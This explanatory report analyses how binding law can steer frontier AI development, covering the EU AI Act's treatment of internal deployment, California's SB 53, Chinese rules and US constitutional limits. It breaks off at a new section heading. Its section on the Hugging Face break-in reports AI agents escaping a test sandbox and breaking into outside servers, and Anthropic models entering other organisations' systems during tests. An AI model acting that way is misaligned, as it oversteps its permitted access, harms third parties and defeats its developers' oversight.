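# How far governments can steer frontier AI research and development through binding rules

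## What does it mean to steer AI research by law?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A few private companies do most of that work. By mid-2025, US state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the European Union had already adopted its AI Act. Many of the state bills dealt with bias in automated decisions. A harder question is whether a government can use law to influence how companies research and build the models themselves, particularly through binding rules, meaning legal duties or prohibitions that a public authority or court can enforce.

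### How a developer makes a frontier model

Work on a new model begins when researchers propose a change to its architecture, its training data or the procedure by which it learns. They usually try the change on small models first, because a full-scale attempt costs too much to repeat often. Ideas that work in these tests are used in pre-training, in which computers process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model predicts well what comes next. Hadfield explains that people write the learning algorithm, and the computer finds by trial and error the mathematical operations that serve the goal. The resulting program has hundreds of billions of steps, which no one can currently interpret.

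A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it further using worked examples, ratings of its answers, and tasks a computer can mark, such as programming problems. Staff and sometimes outside testers then evaluate what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

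Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, often starts well before the public sees the model. According to Anjaly Raj in *AI is now building AI*, around 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) were doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, a leading developer. The last stage is release, when the developer either offers the model to customers through an app or a paid connection to its servers, or publishes the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

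In practice, these stages overlap and repeat. Developers evaluate a model while they are still training it, and return to post-training when the results are disappointing. They also use the model internally to help build its successor, and this loop makes the question of legal control pressing.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers publish, among other things, the share of their AI research and development that AI performs. The company rated its own work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", its model Claude can complete most of a task from a general prompt while a person supervises. By August, Raj reports, 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development had reached AL4, up from less than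 1 per cent in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude grader then assigned the level, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The six-month rise is steep enough that a moderate grading error would not erase it, but the exact figure of 26 per cent deserves little weight.

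The Berkeley nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, has estimated the speed of Anthropic's progress, which a share of tasks does not measure. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers believed much of the gain came from AI's help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the grounds for these conclusions. If the estimate is even roughly right, the pace of AI development and the division of labour between people and machines may change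 before the rules legislators are writing take effect.

### Direction, judgement and practice

Three kinds of matter come up at every stage of this work, and a rule meets a different difficulty with each.

Research direction is the choice of which questions, methods and capabilities a laboratory pursues. A team makes such a choice when it decides to train its next model mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a score, rather than on a larger body of text. Nobody can know beforehand what that choice will yield. AI's progress has so far been more visible in carrying out research than in choosing its direction. For example, the CORE-Bench test gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from a success rate of about 20 per cent in 2024 to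 saturating the test fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a prerequisite for original research, but it does not involve choosing the question.

Technical judgement is expert decision-making under uncertainty, such as deciding whether a test result is reassuring, and competent people can disagree about the same material. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up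 research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before it automated research fully. A legislature could have required Anthropic to write the report, but it is much less clear what statutory provision could have settled which reading of the survey was right.

Development practice is the training, testing, securing, logging and reporting that a developer does while building a model. Controlling access to the model's weights is a typical example. A company can restrict access to named employees, keep a record of every copy and show that record to an inspector, who can check it for missing names without knowing machine learning theory.

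A single stage of development can involve several of these matters. In evaluation, for example, running a prescribed test is practice, deciding what the result means is judgement, and choosing to develop a new kind of test is direction. The same researcher may also move between them within an hour, for instance from "writing experiment code" to "deciding what experiment to run next". Both are examples given by Epoch AI, a research organisation that has proposed a standard catalogue of AI research tasks.

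### What steering involves

The term "steering" comes from political science. In the 1960s, when governments openly aspired to plan social and economic development, West German scholars began to write about political *Steuerung*, or steering, meaning a public authority's deliberate attempt to move part of society towards a chosen goal. Renate Mayntz's *Steering* identifies four elements: a steering subject, typically a government; instruments, in particular law; a policy goal; and a target group whose conduct the government wants to change. An attempt counts as steering even if it fails. The goal doesn't have to be a good one either, and Mayntz faults much of the literature for assuming that governments act to solve shared problems when they may be acting to keep power.

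One example is the national registry of frontier models that Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, though it is not in force. The steering subject would be a national government, and its instrument would be a legal duty to register. A developer that wanted to deploy its most advanced models in the country would have to register them and tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data went into training, where the data came from, what tests it ran and what it knows about the models' capabilities and risks. It would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent disclosure. The target group would include both developers and businesses that buy access to a model, which would have to verify its registration, much as an employer has to check that a new employee may work in the country. The main goal is to let the government see what companies are building.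 Developers would not have to meet a safety standard or run any particular test to register. But if significant risks came to light, the government could rapidly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration, because buyers would have to check that the registration was valid.

Mayntz reviews political scientists' explanations for why the planned reforms of the post-war decades missed their goals. A government may have poor data or a wrong theory of what causes the problem. The registry would have this problem if its threshold, which the 2023 proposal set just beyond the size of GPT-4, stopped covering the models that officials most need to know about. Hadfield and her colleagues expected to move the threshold. A government may also choose the wrong instrument, or lack the money or legal power for the right one. A registry would be the wrong instrument for a government that wanted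 developers to build safer models from the start, because a developer can truthfully register a dangerous model and the government can suspend it only once someone has detected the danger.

Other policies are well designed but fail in practice. Officials may lack the capacity to carry them out, or may not share their aims. Hadfield therefore wants the registry's staff to have enough technical expertise to learn from the disclosures. She also notes that buyers might need a tool to check a model's registration every time their software calls the model, which someone would first have to build. The group a policy targets may also resist it, and a powerful group may subvert it. The duty on buyers is partly a precaution against this, because a developer that refused to register would lose its lawful customers.

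How much resistance a government meets depends on the structure of the field it regulates. Mayntz points out that a government can negotiate with a few large organisations in a way that it cannot with millions of households. Frontier AI is developed by a few large organisations, which are easy to find and consult but are also rich, have good legal advice and hold most of the relevant information.

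### Commands and other instruments

Governments began trying persuasion and financial incentives because commands and prohibitions had disappointed them, and they can still use all of these tools for AI. The tools differ in whom they bind and in what a developer loses by refusing.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a developer loses by declining |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Everyone who falls under its terms, willing or not | A fine, or the right to carry on the activity |
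| Voluntary commitment | The developer that made it, for as long as it chooses | Reputation |
| Subsidy | Developers that accept the money | The money |
| Purchase condition | Suppliers that sign the government's contract | The government's custom |

Binding rules differ from grants and supply contracts in that a developer cannot opt out of them. Courts can enforce the terms of all three, so enforceability alone does not distinguish binding rules. Taxes fall in between, because a company must pay the tax but remains free to carry on the taxed activity.

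METR's work at Anthropic shows how voluntary access differs from access required by law. Chan and Huamani report that METR came at the company's invitation, while the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves. Under the agreed terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Since September, Anthropic has also planned to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such access may well be deeper than any regulator now has, but the company sets its terms and can withdraw it. A regulator with a statutory power to demand documents would not need an invitation, and a company that withheld evidence would have to justify doing so in law.

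### Four ways a matter can lie beyond a rule

People who claim that law cannot control AI research may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The government may lack the legal right to act. Mayntz counts constitutional barriers among the things that keep a government from using the instrument it prefers. A legislature may be convinced that a scientific paper describing a training method is dangerous and still have no power to stop its publication. It would need a different instrument or a different constitution, because better data or more inspectors would not give it that power.

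Frontier AI development may take place outside a government's territory. Early steering theory barely covered this problem because it dealt with nation states and their domestic politics. A frontier developer may train a model in one country, store it in another and sell access in a hundred more. Hadfield's registry would reach foreign developers by making registration a condition of access to the national market, but this works only on companies that want that access. A foreign laboratory that used its model only internally would not need to register.

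Governments mostly know what AI developers have chosen to tell them, because trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements hide the other facts known inside the companies. A duty to disclose can fix this, but it cannot help when developers don't know the facts either. For example, Hadfield cites the finding that a publicly available model, after further training on examples of insecure computer code, also began recommending that users unhappy with their spouses hire a hitman, and no one can explain why. Both problems can occur in the same case. Anthropic withheld from the public most of what METR found informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain about them.

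Lastly, a government may lack the causal means to produce the result it commands, even if it has the authority, the jurisdiction and the facts. A statute can oblige a developer to spend money on safety research, but no one can comply with an order to discover a reliable safety technique by a given date. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further and denied that politics could act as society's steering centre at all. Mayntz ends up close to that position. She calls forceful guidance towards a defined end an illusion under present-day complexity, but she also holds that small-scale steering goes on and that the state keeps important powers to intervene. Her two claims are compatible if the success of steering depends on the size of the goal, and requiring developers to log access to model weights is a far smaller goal than changing what researchers want to find out.

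One measure can run into several of these limits. Suppose a legislature bans a training method. A court may strike down the ban, laboratories in other countries may keep using the method, and inspectors may be unable to tell from a finished model how the developer trained it. Researchers who comply with the ban may also reach the same capability by another method.

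## Which stages of AI development do existing laws cover?

Legislators wrote most AI laws with the supply of a product in mind, so it is unclear which rules apply while a developer is still training a model, testing it or using it in-house. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, and a company may keep a model to itself permanently. Whether a law applies at these stages depends on which event triggers its duties and on its exemptions for research.

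### What brings a model under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the other components that let it do something, such as a chat window or permission to run code. A company that develops either and supplies it under its own name is a provider.

Under Article 2(1), the EU AI Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the market or put it into service in the EU. Placing a system on the market means first making it available in the EU commercially. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use in the EU, either to someone else or for the provider's own use. For general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, the article lists only placing on the market. The Act also applies to deployers in the EU, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority,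 and to providers and deployers elsewhere when someone uses their system's output in the EU.

Article 2(6), one of two research exemptions in the EU AI Act, covers systems and models developed and put into service specifically and solely for scientific research and development. A network that a university built only to study how networks store facts would probably qualify, but a model that a company uses for research and also sells would not.

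Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity, including commercial work, until the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the law, explains that both exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect freedom of science. It also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which has only the temporary protection of Article 2(8). Any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act, so a commercial coding assistant is still covered when scientists use it.

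The Act does not define scientific research, and much of what a frontier laboratory does could be called that. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which also treats scientific and product-oriented research differently. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and to less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research may extend to full-scale production. He derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would count as scientific on both tests, but finding a better way to use the processors on which a company trains its products would not.

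Pistillo acknowledges the analogy's weaknesses. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as work at the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research broadly, including privately funded and applied work, without mentioning scale. A test based on purpose alone is no easier to apply, because a team may devise a new learning method out of curiosity and its employer may build a product on it a year later. The word "sole" probably excludes frontier developers from this exemption more effectively than the chemicals analogy does, because they seldom build a large general-purpose model for only one purpose.

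### Duties that begin before release

Article 55 of the Act seems to impose duties on development work that Article 2(8) exempts. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more explicit. As Pistillo quotes it, signatories must take appropriate measures "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market, and should proceed with development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025).

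On the usual reading of the EU AI Act, releasing a model in the EU triggers duties that also cover its earlier development. Suppose a developer starts the main training run in January, gives the model to its own engineers in May and releases it in the EU in September. The Act applies to the model only from September, but the developer must then be able to show that it assessed the risks in January and May as well. A developer that plans to release a model in the EU therefore has to start complying long before the release.

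Article 2(8) still has an effect under this reading, because small experiments and abandoned projects stay outside the Act. The drawback is that if the developer cancels the September release and keeps the model for its own use, it may never have owed those duties for that model. The Commission's powers to demand documents also apply to providers, a term the Act ties to supplying a model, so officials may have no legal power over a new developer until its first release.

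The Act does impose one earlier duty. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk, which depends on how much computation is used in training. Developers plan that computation in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. This is not easily reconciled with a strict reading of Article 2(8), and suggests that the legislators did not intend the exclusion to remove every duty before release.

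### Does internal deployment count?

Pistillo sets out four arguments for applying the Act to a developer's internal use of its AI, and they differ considerably in strength.

"Putting into service" is the most natural fit for AI systems. The definition includes supply for the provider's own use in the EU, so it doesn't require an outside customer. If an American developer gives an internal research agent to its engineers in Dublin, it has arguably put that system into service. The engineers' employer could also be a deployer, because the Act defines deploying as using a system, without restricting the kind of use. If the agent stays in California but sends its results to Dublin, the rule on output used in the EU may apply instead.

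Under these three arguments the system is in scope, but the Act's heavier duties on systems apply only to high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI research is not on the list. The duty to assess systemic risk applies to models rather than systems, and only once they are placed on the market.

Pistillo's remaining argument is that using a model internally in a business counts as placing it on the market. The Act defines that phrase through supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which need not involve a sale, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example. But he concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. A court that accepted it would have to explain why the legislators used two terms.

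Pistillo's best argument for covering models avoids that difficulty by relying on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A frontier model is of little use for research until the developer connects it to tools, files and computers, which makes it part of a system, so almost every serious internal deployment would count. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not the more dangerous general-purpose models.

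The strongest objection comes from a sentence in the same recital, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. A model that only helps researchers explore ideas fits this description quite well. Article 3(63) also supports this objection, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

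A developer could also argue that Article 2(1) omits putting models into service, and that Recital 97 cannot add it. Pistillo cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, C-215/88, for the principle that a recital can cast light on a legal rule, but the same judgment holds that a recital cannot itself constitute a rule.

The Act probably covers a model that a company uses internally to write or run the products it sells, because that work is essential to a service for third parties. It probably does not cover a model that the company uses only for exploratory research and never intends to sell. Much of the work at a frontier developer falls between these cases. For example, an agent that designs the training of next year's product is not providing a current service, though the company's business may depend on it. Pistillo calls the matter an open question.

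The European Commission has not settled whether the EU AI Act covers AI that companies keep in-house. The guidelines that Andrš relies on in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) date from July 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Digital Omnibus amendments became applicable on 27 July 2026, but Mayer Brown (2026) describes their aim as simplifying implementation and reducing overlaps with other regulation. In November 2026 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, briefed the Act's advisory forum on the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so its officials are evidently following the subject. Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume the Act excludes AI they keep in-house.

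### What the Commission can do

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct failings or reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was gaining 38 staff, that the Commission reserved the right to interview company employees, and that it had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That channel could be important for overseeing internal deployment, since outsiders have no other way of knowing that an unreleased model exists.

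The AI Office first used these powers within a month. It sent formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of models already on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including some from China. The other set covered copyright and training data.

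These requests mostly concerned products that people could already buy. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. According to Mondaq, the office also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, so it would supervise a developer's internal agents too, if the Act covers them.

### American and Chinese triggers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework stating which risks they test for and what they will do about them. The framework must explicitly cover catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk.

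SB 53 also has a different trigger. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computation, even if it has never sold anything. It becomes a large frontier developer if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Only some duties, such as publishing a report on each new model, depend on deployment, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. The company in the earlier example, which cancelled its September launch, would still have had to describe how it managed the risks of its engineers using the model in May.

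SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It exempts smaller companies from most of the framework duties, however dangerous their experiments are. It also does not require developers to get the state's permission to start a training run or use a model internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

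China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. For public services, the duties extend back into development. The provider must use lawfully obtained training data, and must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. A model used only internally is outside these measures, as it may be outside the EU's rules.

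China also regulates research directly, through separate ethics review measures that took effect in December 2023. Institutions must submit certain scientific projects to an ethics committee before starting them, and projects on a set list need a second review by outside experts. The list includes algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry safety or health risks. Many frontier projects would fit neither description, but the measures apply from the start of research, a stage that the EU AI Act exempts.

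No US federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model, or to notify the government before training, using or releasing one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest. It used emergency production powers to make companies report large training runs, including planned ones, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. General laws on fraud, consumer protection, exports and computer crime still apply.

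Several bills are pending, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the latter in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. That requirement would be much stricter than anything in SB 53, but it would still apply at the point of deployment.

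The table compares the laws in force by stage. The California column also describes New York's position from 2027 in its main lines.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early experiments | Excluded | No specific duty | Ethics review for listed projects |
| Main training run | Risk duties, if the developer later markets the model | Makes the company a frontier developer | Data rules for models behind public services |
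| Testing before release | Risk duties on the same condition | Framework must cover it | Security assessment for some public services |
| Internal deployment | Disputed | Covered by name | Outside the generative AI rules |
| Release and after | Covered | Covered | Covered, if offered to the public |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material to help them with the evaluation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released,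 according to Faegre Drinker (2026). An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Andrš.

Before the break-in, California's SB 53 applied most clearly. It required OpenAI to publish and follow a framework covering the internal use of its frontier models. The law does not define internal use, but running a model in one's own test would seem to qualify. In the EU, Article 55 required OpenAI to assess systemic risks across the lifecycle of any model it already sold there, including risks from further testing. Whether EU law also covered the unreleased model depends on the dispute about internal deployment, and OpenAI has a good argument that Article 2(8) exempts a model under evaluation.

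Legal views differ on whether the Act covers the break-in. Some legal experts think it does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

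This makes practical sense, since tests are exempt because they are supposed to be contained, but it is harder to find in the text of the Act. Article 2(1) does not mention a model's escape, and an agent that breaks into a server has not obviously been supplied to anyone. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Act does not exempt testing under real conditions. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned a trial inside an isolated environment, so the accident does not easily fit that definition.

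Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This may be a better argument for the Commission, because the breach would lie in OpenAI's preparation for the test and the Commission would not need to show that the escape itself was a market event. It would still need to connect the failure to a model the Act covers, which is easier for Sol than for the research model.

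Ordinary computer-crime law has no exemption for AI research, and it applies whether or not a model is on the market. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to do much the same. These laws plainly cover the agents' access, which Hugging Face had not authorised, but there may be no one who committed an offence. The offences require a person who meant to gain entry, and an AI agent is not a person in law. Engineers who told the agents to attack targets in a closed test did not thereby intend an attack on an outside company. The case would be quite different if someone at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and let it continue, but nothing in the public accounts cited here shows that.

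SB 53's reporting duties are limited and may not have covered the break-in. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in might qualify because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not escape, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the model deceived OpenAI and whether the risk was high enough.

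Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Anthropic found its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the Commission before their incidents became public. Virkkunen later confirmed to ECO and other journalists that the companies had filed reports. She said the Commission still lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and had found that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

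The Commission therefore asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said it sent these further questions in early November, while Bloomberg's sources say it approached the companies in October. It had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not imposed any penalty, and a spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

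The duty to assess risk already applied in July, but the Act's article on fines for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, some weeks after the break-in. If proceedings open, OpenAI could object to a fine for what it did before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case over failings that continued into August, such as an incomplete incident report or a risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

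## How far do constitutions protect research from regulation?

The EU AI Act exempts early experiments, and California's SB 53 places no specific duty on them. A legislature could extend its rules to these experiments, but it would then be regulating scientists' work more directly, and constitutions protect some of that work. The US Constitution does not mention research, so an American laboratory usually has to argue that a rule restricts its speech. The German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protect research, but allow legislators to limit it for good enough reasons.

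The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds only governments, so a company may forbid its own staff to publish. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. If a law pursues some other aim and restricts speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. A law that regulates only conduct faces neither test. American lawyers therefore argue mainly about which test, if any, applies to papers, code, models and outputs.

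### Publishing research

A paper describing a training method is speech, and its protection is stronger and more settled than that of code, models or outputs. A law that blocked the paper before publication would be a prior restraint, which US courts presume unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

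In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin found that a technical article met this standard. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author said he had pieced together from unclassified sources. The judge held that the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment they are created, covered the article and that the danger justified a preliminary injunction. A newspaper then printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine published its article.

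The decision was one trial judge's provisional ruling, so it binds no other court. It is also the only case to test the secrecy of nuclear research directly against the First Amendment, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). A government lawyer could cite it to argue that courts may sometimes block publication of a scientific paper, but would still have to prove that a particular AI paper was comparably dangerous.

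The right to publish a result does not include a right to run the experiment. The Supreme Court has called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment, but it has never held that scientists have a constitutional right to experiment, and American governments routinely restrict research on people, animals and dangerous pathogens. A legislature that wanted to stop a line of AI research could therefore more easily defend a law regulating the experiments than one regulating the papers.

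### Writing code

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A federal district court in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

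In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the scheme gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts. The panel said it was not holding that all software is expressive, and it left open the status of object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

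*Bernstein* is famous, but its legal authority is limited. Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended in 2003 without another appellate ruling on the question. The panel's opinion is therefore not precedent, even in California. Other judges may find the district court's rulings persuasive but aren't bound by them.

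*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the export rules on encryption, which had since been relaxed, but did not strike them down. It added that judges should consider what code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it.

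Since then, several courts have accepted that code can be speech but still upheld restrictions on it, because the restrictions were aimed at what the code does. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. A researcher who publishes a training program to explain an idea probably has some protection, but that protection would seldom defeat a rule about what anyone may do with the program.

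### Training or holding a model

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. They compare weights to object code because no one writes or reads the trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the panel only left the question open. Their main point doesn't depend on that case. The law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein have also argued that weights almost never express anyone's ideas, because a machine produces them and people cannot understand them.

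*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite result. Paradis argues that algorithms are mostly instructions, and courts usually review limits on distributing instructions under intermediate scrutiny. But he considers weights to be data that represent a body of speech, which the developer has selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech as expressive activity, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the curation of training data differently. He considers it irrelevant that people can't read weights, since they can't read the etchings on a CD either. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models.

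The CD comparison is the weakest part of Paradis's argument. A CD player recovers the song the musicians recorded, but a model can produce countless texts that none of its developers chose. Paradis is more persuasive when he imagines a model trained only on Fox News transcripts. A law that prohibited this choice of data because of its politics would target a viewpoint, whether or not the weights count as speech.

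A compute threshold, by contrast, applies regardless of the content of a model's training data. Developers could still cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper, partly because it fell almost entirely on the largest papers. If a language model is speech, computation is arguably comparable to ink and paper, and the government would need a good justification for a duty that applies only to the largest training runs. Greater danger from more capable models would be a good justification if the government could support it with evidence.

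No appeals court has decided whether training a model is protected. The question arose in April 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. The company claimed that the law would force it to alter its chatbot Grok's training and outputs (Cahill 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). The US Justice Department joined the case, but on equal-protection grounds (CNA, *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), so the case is unlikely to settle the question. There is even less law on possessing a model. If weights are speech, possessing them is probably protected too. If not,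 a government can regulate their storage much as it regulates the storage of other dangerous things.

### A model's outputs

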